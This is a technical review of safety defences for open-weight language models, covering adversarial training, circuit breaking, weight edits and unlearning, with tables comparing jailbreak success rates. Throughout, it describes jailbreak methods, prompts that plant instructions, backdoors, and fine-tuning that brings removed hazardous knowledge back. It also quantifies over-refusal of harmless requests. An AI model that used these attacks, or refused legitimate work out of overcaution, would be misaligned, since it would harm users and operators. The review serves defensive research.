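### The limits of labelled data

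GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data for the high-stakes probes, so a high score may partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues compared samples of these labels with human labels and found substantial agreement, sometimes more than between the humans. The probe still made some crude errors on handwritten prompts. For example, it flagged a question about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not when the word "emergency" was removed.

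Test sets also contain only the kinds of harm somebody thought to collect, in proportions the researchers chose, so they are little help in estimating how often each kind will occur on a particular service. The operator needs that rate to work out how many alarms will be real. Test sets don't measure resistance to adaptive attacks either, and Kramár and colleagues claim no significant improvement there.

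A miss on labelled data doesn't necessarily lead to harm. The Gemini probes classify prompts, and the model may still refuse a request that the probes miss. How much a 42% miss rate matters therefore depends on how many of the missed requests the model refuses, and measuring that requires attacking the model itself.

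## Adversarial training: results against test attacks

If an activation monitor misses a harmful request, the only remaining defence is the resistance the developer trained into the model. An operator can try to strengthen that resistance with adversarial training.

### An attack inside the training loop

Ordinary refusal training gives the model a harmful request $x$ and adjusts the weights so that a refusal $y$ becomes more likely. Adversarial training first adds a perturbation $\delta$, a change chosen to make the model fail. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the standard version as

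$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ turns the input into activations, $g_\theta$ turns them into an answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss against the desired answer $y_i$. The inner step, the maximum, holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step, the minimum, holds that perturbation fixed and updates the weights to reduce the loss. Without the limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation's length, the inner step could scramble the input until no answer would make sense.

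Both steps use gradients. The inner step usually uses projected gradient descent, which moves $\delta$ a little in the direction that raises the loss and shrinks it back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows longer than that. After several rounds, the outer step updates the weights. This changes the model, so the next batch needs a new search for $\delta$.

This suits images, where every pixel can change slightly. Text is harder, because a token is a word fragment that can only be swapped for another, not changed slightly. A suffix of 20 tokens from the gpt-oss vocabulary has about $10^{106}$ possible forms. The gradient gives the direction in which to move a token's vector, but there is usually no token at the place it points to. A common workaround, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeatedly uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model on the candidates to find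 the best one. R2D2, a defence that trains on GCG suffixes, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training in a comparison reported in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024).

Perturbing numbers instead of words takes less computation. The numbers can be embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token) or activations at a deeper layer. Both can change by any small amount, so projected gradient descent works on them directly, but only for someone who has the weights. Casper, Schulze and colleagues also suggest that deeper layers represent concepts in a more compressed form, so a small shift there may trigger a failure that only a very unusual prompt would otherwise cause. Some of these shifts correspond to no possible text. The researchers accept this because they use the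 perturbations as stand-ins for unforeseen attacks, not as a defence against attackers who edit activations.

### Latent adversarial training

The untargeted version differs from the formula above only in where the perturbation goes:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues perturb one fairly early layer of a transformer and clip the result to the range of activations in the current batch, which keeps the search in a region the model uses. The inner step lowers the probability of the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, this improved the trade-off between ordinary and adversarial accuracy by only about 1% more than perturbing the embeddings did. The gains on image classification were far larger.

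In some settings, adversarial training on inputs or activations strengthened a backdoor in a language model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. An operator that downloads weights from an unfamiliar publisher therefore can't assume that adversarial training will remove any backdoors.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack targeted, so that it pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer $\tilde{y}$:

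$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\big)$$

Their procedure for jailbreaks has four parts:

1. Each training example joins a harmful request to a harmful completion and a refusal. Mistral-7B wrote the requests, Zephyr-7B-Beta the harmful completions and Llama-2-7B-chat the refusals.
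2. The inner step adds perturbations to the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own length limit. It changes only the tokens of the prompt, because the two completions differ.
3. The outer step trains the model to give the refusal, and to avoid the harmful completion, while the perturbations are in place.
4. A further term preserves ordinary behaviour, using harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset. For Llama 2 the researchers mixed in normal training on these conversations. For Llama 3 they penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the trained model, which measures how far the two models' probabilities for the next token differ, and this generally worked better.

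The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request until the target model complies. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and in a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The last column gives results for refusal training combined with attacks on both embeddings and activations.

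| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (searched suffix) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU exam questions answered correctly | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
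| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

On Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. No training run took more than 12 hours, and all but the R2D2 runs fitted on one GPU, so most operators could afford latent training.

The attack figures overstate the models' vulnerability in some ways and understate it in others. After reading replies by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader marked as successful had failed. But all six tests use standard published methods, and when the researchers looked for jailbreaks themselves, they found some that worked on the hardened Llama 3. An untargeted variant did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others, so the harmful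 completions seem to help.

### Circuit breaking

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breaking, a training method that uses no inner attack. The idea is that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, whatever the prompt, so training can disrupt those states without knowing the prompt.

The method needs a frozen copy of the original model and two sets of text. With $h_0$ for the original activations and $h_\theta$ for those of the model in training, the losses on harmful text $x$ and harmless text $x'$ are

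$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{break}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x),\, h_\theta(x))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \big\| h_0(x') - h_\theta(x') \big\|_2$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction until they reach a right angle, after which it has no further effect. The second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two. On harmful text, the later layers then receive activations they were not trained to process, and the output becomes incoherent.

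Circuit breaking is awkward to score because it can make a model answer jailbreaks with repeated or meaningless text. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, included a circuit-breaking version of Llama-3-8B in their comparison but left out its attack success rates because it did this so often. They see this as a practical drawback. The nonsense gives an attacker nothing, but an operator's legitimate users may get it too, with no explanation, if their questions resemble harmful ones.

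The measured side effects were small. The model refused 13.3% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 10.0% before adversarial training. Every other defence in the comparison increased these refusals by more. The model's MMLU score fell from 62.6% to 61.2%.

### The price in refused requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, particularly those that share words or themes with harmful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues tested for it with harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones, and the hardened Llama 3 answered 99.8% of them. In Yi and colleagues' tests, the same kind of training raised refusals on OR-Bench, a public set of borderline requests, from 10.0% to 44.6%. In 2026, another group found a rise from 10.0% to 38.4% on the same base model. Both groups were proposing a rival method, so neither had much reason to tune targeted latent training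 well. Even so, two separate groups found a large increase in over-refusal that the original test did not detect.

Yi and colleagues explain this drawback by looking at activations. Before adversarial training, the activations for borderline requests were close to those for harmless ones, but afterwards they lay between those for harmless and harmful requests. The researchers' method, LATPC, attacks the model during training and then corrects for this shift while the model runs.

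The training part takes its perturbation from averages instead of searching for one. It computes the mean difference $\hat{D}$ between activations on harmful and harmless requests, much as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction, and keeps only the components that vary least from one pair of requests to the next. A mask $M$ of zeros and ones makes that selection. The attack subtracts the result from the activation of a harmful request:

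$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda\, M \odot \hat{D}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\odot$ multiplies matching components. The model learns to refuse despite the subtraction, and normal training on general text runs alongside.

The correction uses a linear probe at each layer that separates borderline requests from plainly harmless ones. If the probe's probability for "borderline" exceeds a small value $P_0$, the operator's software moves the activation just far enough along the probe's direction $w$ to bring the probability down to $P_0$:

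$$h' = h + \frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - w\cdot h - b}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The next table gives figures before and after LATPC. The attack success rates use HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. "Adaptive Attack" is the name of a published method that uses random search to find tokens that complete a prompt template. It is older than LATPC and was not designed to defeat it.

| Model | PAIR | "Adaptive Attack" | Over-refusal | MMLU |
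|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.4% → 17.0% | 91.8% → 13.8% | 10.0% → 26.2% | 62.6% → 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.5% → 37.7% | 94.3% → 26.4% | 22.5% → 45.0% | 54.9% → 53.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 68.6% → 40.3% | 24.5% → 0.0% | 13.1% → 33.1% | 48.3% → 49.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 84.2% → 73.6% | 88.7% → 79.2% | 28.5% → 29.7% | 68.3% → 68.1% |

Exam scores barely change, so an operator that checked only MMLU would miss the rise in over-refusal, which roughly doubles or worse on three of the four models. On the fourth, Qwen2-7B, over-refusal hardly changes, but neither does the success of the two strongest attacks. On Llama 3, LATPC was no better than targeted latent training against PAIR or "Adaptive Attack". Its advantage was that it refused fewer borderline requests, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because another table in the paper gives a different figure for Llama's over-refusal, 36.2%.

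The correction step reduced refusals, as intended, but its effect on safety differed between models. On Llama 3, it cut the success rate of "Adaptive Attack" from 67.9% to 13.8%, so most of the protection in the table's best row came from a step meant to make the model more permissive. On Mistral, it raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. This is easier to understand, because the step pushes an attacker's request towards the harmless side if it passes for borderline. An operator could not have predicted either result from the formula and would have to test the full system on its own model.

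Success rates also depend heavily on which harmful requests the testers choose. Yi and colleagues tested the same trained Llama models on a second set of requests, AdvBench. "Adaptive Attack" succeeded on 76% of AdvBench requests without a defence and 63% with LATPC, a relative reduction of 17%, compared with 85% on HarmBench. Targeted latent training was also much less effective on AdvBench, with a success rate of 67%, compared with 12.9% on HarmBench.

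### Training against more kinds of failure

One possible reason for this uneven protection is that the training attacks are too alike. Targeted latent training always pushes the model towards a prepared harmful completion, and methods that subtract a refusal direction tend to produce plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also get harmful answers in the form of code, fiction or another language. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that searches for many different failures at once and needs no harmful completions.

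Their inner step optimises 64 directions $v_1, \dots, v_{64}$, each of length one. It adds one direction at a time to every token at layer 10 and measures the average change $c_k$ that this causes at layer 20 over a batch of eight harmful requests. These changes form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the search maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

$$V^{*} = \arg\max_{V} \|C(V)\|_{*}, \qquad \|C\|_{*} \le \sum_{k} \|c_k\|_2$$

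The two sides are equal only when all the columns are perpendicular. For instance, two changes of length one give a norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but about 1.41 if they are identical. The search therefore favours changes that are large, similar across requests and different from each other. Some of the resulting directions made the model comply directly, while others led to role-play, code or replies in other languages. The outer step then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these directions, with a Kullback–Leibler term to preserve its answers to harmless requests.

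Finding one direction takes 0.012 seconds on average, against 0.85 seconds for one targeted perturbation. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the method finds all 64 directions together, which takes about 0.8 seconds and needs roughly 64 times the activation memory during the search.

The attack scores below are averages over seven attacks, calculated from the published results. They measure how harmful the replies were on a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 10 does not mean that one attack in ten succeeded. The code-based attack, CodeChameleon, hides the request in a programming task. The last column is the average accuracy on three tests of science, mathematics and truthfulness.

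| Model | Training | All attacks | Code-based attack | Over-refusal | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| | Targeted | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| | Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| | Targeted | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| | Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
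| | Targeted | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| | Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

The results on the code-based attack are the best evidence for the researchers' explanation. Targeted training hardly changed the attack's score, while target-free training cut it by about two thirds. In a separate test on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all of them, which suggests that the variety of directions matters more than their number.

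Over-refusal still doubled on Llama and more than doubled on the other two models. The real figure may be higher, because both Chen's and Yi's groups trained on OR-Bench requests and tested on different requests from the same source. Over-refusal figures also aren't comparable between papers. The unmodified Mistral-7B refused 1.2% of borderline requests in one study and 22.5% in the other, although both used OR-Bench.

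Fluent attacks remain more effective than gibberish in all of these results. After target-free training, GCG's nonsense suffixes scored 1.3 on Qwen, while TAP, which uses a language model to search through rewordings of the request, scored 11.6. On the Llama 3 that Yi and colleagues hardened, GCG succeeded 0.6% of the time and PAIR, another fluent attack, 17%. Results for fluent attacks matter more to an operator because ordinary users can reword a request by hand.

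These scores are also weaker evidence if the attack reused prompts that had worked on the original model instead of running against the defended one. An operator that repeats the tests should therefore attack its own trained version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors to activations tests only straight-line changes from the model's normal states, whereas real jailbreaks probably change those states in more complicated ways.

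### Refusal as a weight edit

All the methods so far need training. In Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), *Turning the Spell Around*, the researchers strengthen refusal by a direct edit called rank-one safety injection. It finds the refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions, scales it to length one as $\hat{s}$, and changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

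$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat{s}\, \bar{w}^{\top}$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For an input $u$, the edited matrix adds $\alpha(\bar{w}\cdot u)\,\hat{s}$ to its usual output. Since $\bar{w}\cdot u$ is the average of the entries in that usual output, the push towards refusal grows with this average. The formula allows the average to be negative, in which case the edit pushes away from refusal, so the argument for the edit depends on its test results.

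These results are good for a method that needs so little compute. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of role-play jailbreaks from the DAN collection fell from 40.3% to 11.7%, and that of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. The model's MMLU score did not drop. It still answered 99% of ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, but these are not borderline requests and would reveal little of the over-refusal that OR-Bench measures. The edit harmed small models more. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 91.4% of the ordinary requests after the edit, down from 98.6%.

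The edit can also restore refusals to models that were deliberately fine-tuned to ignore safety rules, such as the open-weight Dolphin models. These models have little refusal signal to amplify, so the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests, measured the direction while the prompt was in place, and removed the prompt after the edit. Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B then refused 100% of direct harmful requests, up from 65.8%. When they measured the direction without the prompt, the edited 24-billion-parameter Dolphin refused less than it had before any edit.

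Although the same Dolphin-Llama model scored perfectly on direct requests after the edit, DAN jailbreaks still succeeded against it 82.3% of the time, only slightly less than the 90.3% before. An operator that has to start from an uncensored model might use the edit against careless misuse, but not against anyone who looks up a jailbreak. Even these figures come from static attacks, since Abu Shairah and colleagues tested with published collections of prompts.

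### Reasoning models and adaptive attackers

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives attackers another opening because a model can recognise a request as harmful and then reason its way into complying. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026), Shah, Brinkmann and Angell proposed a defence that acts just before the reasoning starts, and tested it with attackers trained against each defended model.

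Each training pair consists of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. Once the chat template is in place, the two prompts share only their last few tokens, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's reasoning. These are the template tokens where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal in older models. The method trains the model so that, at these positions $T$ and at every layer $\ell$, its activations on the jailbreak match those of the original model on the plain request:

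$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t \in T} \big\| h_\theta(p_{\text{jailbreak}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t] \big\|^2$$

A second term applies the same loss to harmless prompts, comparing the trained model with the original. Circuit breaking pushes activations away from their old values, whereas this method moves the model's activations on a jailbreak towards a state in which it already refuses. The method can therefore only extend refusals the model already has. If an operator's fine-tuning has trained the model to accept the plain request, consistency training will train it to accept the jailbreak as well.

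Training used about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts per model. The static test applied fixed jailbreaks to new harmful requests. For the adaptive test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate 7-billion-parameter attacker against each defended model. Each attacker was trained on 15 harmful requests and then had 40 attempts at each of 85 new ones, revising its prompts based on the replies. One success in the 40 attempts counted as a break.

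| Model | Static attacks | Adaptive attacker | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 4.5% | 94% → 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 0% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 2.4% | 100% → 14% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 11.2% | 88% → 33% | 69.6% → 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 1.0% | 97% → 0% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

Static tests are misleading, as the first row shows. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B looked fairly safe against fixed jailbreaks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94% of requests. After training, three of the five models resisted attack almost completely.

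That is the strongest adversarial result among these methods, but the attack may have been weak. Its prompts came from a Qwen2.5-7B model working from PAIR-style examples, and the defence had trained on jailbreaks from PAIR and the same Qwen model, so the attacker may have started from the kind of prompt the defence had learned to resist. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed jailbreaks still worked on 4.5% of requests, while 40 adaptive attempts worked on 1%. A strong adaptive attacker should do at least as well as a fixed list, which gives some reason to suspect that this one was weak. The two confidence intervals overlap, however, so chance could also explain the difference.

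Shah and colleagues compared activation consistency training with training on the model's written output, in which the model learns to reproduce its whole response to the plain request, including its reasoning, when it sees the jailbreak. The two methods did equally well against the adaptive attacker on GPT-OSS-20B, but on Qwen3-8B the attacker succeeded 30% of the time against output training and 0% against activation consistency training. Output training lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.4 points, while activation consistency training lowered them by 2.7 to 7.9 points. The largest drop was on GPT-OSS-20B, so an operator of that model gets little in return for the greater loss of ability.

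The defence seems to act before the reasoning begins. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with one from the undefended model that ended in a decision to comply, the activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the output-trained models complied. An operator can also block this attack at the server by preventing users from writing any part of the model's reply.

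Planted instructions were much harder to stop. The researchers trained separate versions to ignore commands hidden in text that a user asks the model to process. On Qwen3-8B, this training cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 64.8% to 0.7%. An attacker trained on the defended model and given eight tries per example still succeeded 59.3% of the time, down from 96.3%. Eight independent tries at 0.7% each would succeed about 5% of the time, so the extra tries cannot explain the difference. On Gemma-4-E4B, the adaptive attacker still succeeded on nearly every example. The attacker had just 1.5 billion parameters. The tests covered single exchanges, not agents that browse and call tools, where planted text is most dangerous.

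These models are more recent than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models in most of the other comparisons, but they are still small. The largest model in any of these studies has 24 billion parameters, so an operator of gpt-oss-120b would have to extrapolate from the results. Shah and colleagues also do not settle how well the defence survives further fine-tuning, so it would be prudent to harden the model after the last round of fine-tuning.

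Their attackers could only send prompts and read replies, and they warn that attacks with direct access to gradients might get through.

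## Unlearning: tests of whether removed knowledge comes back

Unlearning tries to remove a model's hazardous knowledge, whereas adversarial training teaches the model to refuse but leaves the knowledge in place. The operator supplies a forget set of text on the hazardous subject and a retain set of text that represents everything the model should keep.

### Measuring what a model still knows

Most studies measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The biology part has 1,273 questions on topics such as dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses, and another part covers cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but they cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge.

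Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. On this measure, unlearning succeeds if the WMDP score falls close to 25% while scores on general exams such as MMLU barely move. A model can sometimes pick the right option from clues in the wording, so *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) includes a subset of questions meant to exclude such shortcuts. A low score can also mislead, because a model that has stopped answering in the required format will score poorly even if it still has the knowledge.

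### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the hazardous text less probable instead of more probable. Nothing limits how high the loss can climb, so the model may lose the ability to write at all. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested nine unlearning methods on three recent open-weight models. Gradient ascent cut Qwen3.5-35B's score on the biology questions from 83.2% to 25.0%, but its MMLU score also fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, close to guessing, and it no longer solved any school mathematics problems.

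Gradient difference adds a term that keeps the loss on the retain set low:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

This protected Qwen3.5's general abilities much better, but the biology score barely fell, ending at 81.0%. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the unlimited forget term with one that levels off. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out that gradient ascent sends the model along a new path rather than reversing the original training, and leaves the internal representations largely intact.

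Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the activations instead of the output. With $h_\theta(t)$ for the activation of token $t$ at a chosen layer and $h_{\theta_0}(t)$ for its value in the original model, RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\,\in\,\text{forget}}\big\| h_\theta(t) - c\,u \big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t\,\in\,\text{retain}}\big\| h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_0}(t) \big\|_2^2$$

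The vector $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. The forget loss, on the left, pulls activations on hazardous text towards this meaningless target, and the retain loss keeps all other activations where they were. Circuit breaking has a similar retain loss but only turns activations away from their old direction, without giving them a new one. On Qwen3.5, RMU lowered the biology score to 44.1% and left MMLU at 82.4%.

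A third approach starts from a model that has already gone through one of these procedures and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce its output probabilities on general text. This is distillation. If the student starts from random weights, it can learn only what the unlearned model shows in its outputs, and knowledge that the first model hides should stay behind. Training a student from nothing costs a great deal, so Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

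$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a new random network. Values in between save computation but leave more of the old weights.

### The relearning test

Researchers test whether the knowledge is gone by fine-tuning the unlearned model on text from the removed subject and recording how quickly its score on that subject recovers. They can report the score after a fixed amount of fine-tuning or count the tokens needed to reach a chosen score. In careful studies, they try several learning rates and report the result for the one that recovers the most, since a real attacker would also look for the most effective rate.

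The test needs a comparison with a model that never saw the material. Even that model will learn some biology from biology text, so a rising score alone doesn't prove that anything was hidden. If the unlearned model reaches the same score much faster, it was recovering knowledge it still had. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version in which the attacker fine-tunes on one set of facts and the testers ask about a separate set. Facts that return without being in the fine-tuning text must already have been in the weights.

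Lee and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that a model can behave as if it had forgotten something it still knows. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until almost no difference remained. They also trained a model with random initial weights to copy the same outputs. The two copies would have been hard to tell apart by their answers to questions. But in 500 steps of fine-tuning on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned the language far faster than the English-only model, while the copy that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

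Full-size models can regain unlearned knowledge without an attack. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. The table gives scores on the biology questions before and after this fine-tuning. The last row shows Jin and colleagues' own method, which moves the knowledge into removable parts of the network.

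| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% → 82.2% | 66.9% → 83.0% | 28.6% → 77.4% |
| NPO | 76.4% → 76.0% | 76.9% → 77.6% | 65.0% → 67.8% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| Removable experts | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

RMU lost nearly all of its effect on two of the three models after fine-tuning, although it had seemed to work well on all three. NPO's scores were stable mainly because it had removed so little knowledge. Cybersecurity knowledge came back more slowly. On Qwen3.5, RMU's score on those questions rose from 27.5% to 40.6%, about halfway to the 55.3% that the original model scored after the same fine-tuning.

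This was a long round of training for an operator, but an attacker who trains on text about the unlearned subject needs much less. According to O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning in earlier studies consistently undid such safeguards within several hundred steps.

### Methods built to resist relearning

In Lee and colleagues' small-scale tests, distillation slowed relearning after every unlearning method they tried. One test removed a model's knowledge of Korean, and the other removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. When the unlearned model was damaged most before distillation, the distilled model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed far less labelling, because only 0.01% of the pretraining data had to be marked as harmful or harmless.

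The gain was less clear on hazardous knowledge. On Gemma-2-2B, distillation into a mildly damaged copy ($\alpha = 0.25$) made both RMU and an entropy-based method more resistant to seven kinds of relearning attack. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. Operators would face the same problem, because they don't have the original corpus and most don't have a developer's computing budget.

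MUDMAN, a meta-learning method by Sondej and colleagues, runs relearning attacks during unlearning. It periodically copies the model and trains the copy on the forget set, as an attacker would. It then computes the change that would make the copy forget and applies it to the main model. The researchers hypothesise that simple unlearning leaves harmful parts of the network inactive, so gradients can no longer identify them, and that attacking the copy reactivates these parts so that training can continue to erase them.

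Their more original step is a filter on the updates. For each weight, with $g_u$ the unlearning gradient and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss on the retain set,

$$g = g_u \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,g_u\, g_r > 0\,]$$

The bracketed factor is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they don't. A weight therefore changes only when the same small step would also reduce the loss on material the model should keep. In tests on models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters, this filter accounted for most of the method's advantage over TAR, an earlier meta-learning defence. Sondej and colleagues put that advantage at 40%.

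There are three reasons to discount this figure. First, the researchers removed TAR's opening stage and rebuilt the rest to fit their own training loop. Second, they chose each method's settings by running hundreds of trials and keeping those that scored best after a fixed relearning attack, so the reported results are for defences tuned against that attack. Third, on the biology questions, the model without unlearning scored only 43.5% after relearning. That is 18.5 points above guessing, which leaves far less for a method to remove than on a current model.

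Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025), in *AntiDote*, apply the idea of simulated tampering to refusals. They start from the problem

$$\min_\theta \max_{A}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big(A(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

where $A$ is any fine-tuning attack on the weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the attacked model prefers a harmful reply to a safe one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}$ measures lost ability. This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the attacker changes the weights instead of the input or the activations. A full fine-tuning run for every training step would take far too long. A second network therefore reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a small patch for the weights, designed to make the model comply. The model learns to prefer the safe reply with the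 patch in place, and in separate steps without the patch it practises ordinary tasks.

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters against 52 attacks. In the best case, they report 27.4% more robustness than rival defences. They also report a loss of less than 0.5% on tests of general ability. The method leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. It may interest an operator whose fine-tuning keeps weakening refusals, though the simulated attack is a small patch and full fine-tuning can change every weight.

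### Removable experts

Jin and colleagues try to gather the knowledge in one place and cut it out. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight for each token. REX has three stages:

1. It adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the ones that hazardous text uses more often than general text does.
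2. It trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts. General text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Extra loss terms teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart.
3. It deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

The table above shows much smaller rebounds for REX than for the other methods that had removed a lot of knowledge. It is less clear how much of REX's removal comes from deleting experts. On Intern-S2, the deletion lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the drop on this model. This was also the model where the knowledge returned most, with the score rising to 55.0%.

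The fine-tuning method also favours REX in this comparison. Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts before the 250 million tokens of training and deleted them again afterwards, so whatever the model relearned about biology could collect in those experts and be removed with them. An operator that uses REX on its own model can do the same by keeping the deleted experts offline and attaching them whenever it fine-tunes. A thief who has only the cut-down model would have to fine-tune it without them, and these figures don't measure the effect of doing that.

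REX reduces general ability more than RMU does. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the drop. An operator in medicine or biotechnology would lose some of the knowledge it wants the model for.

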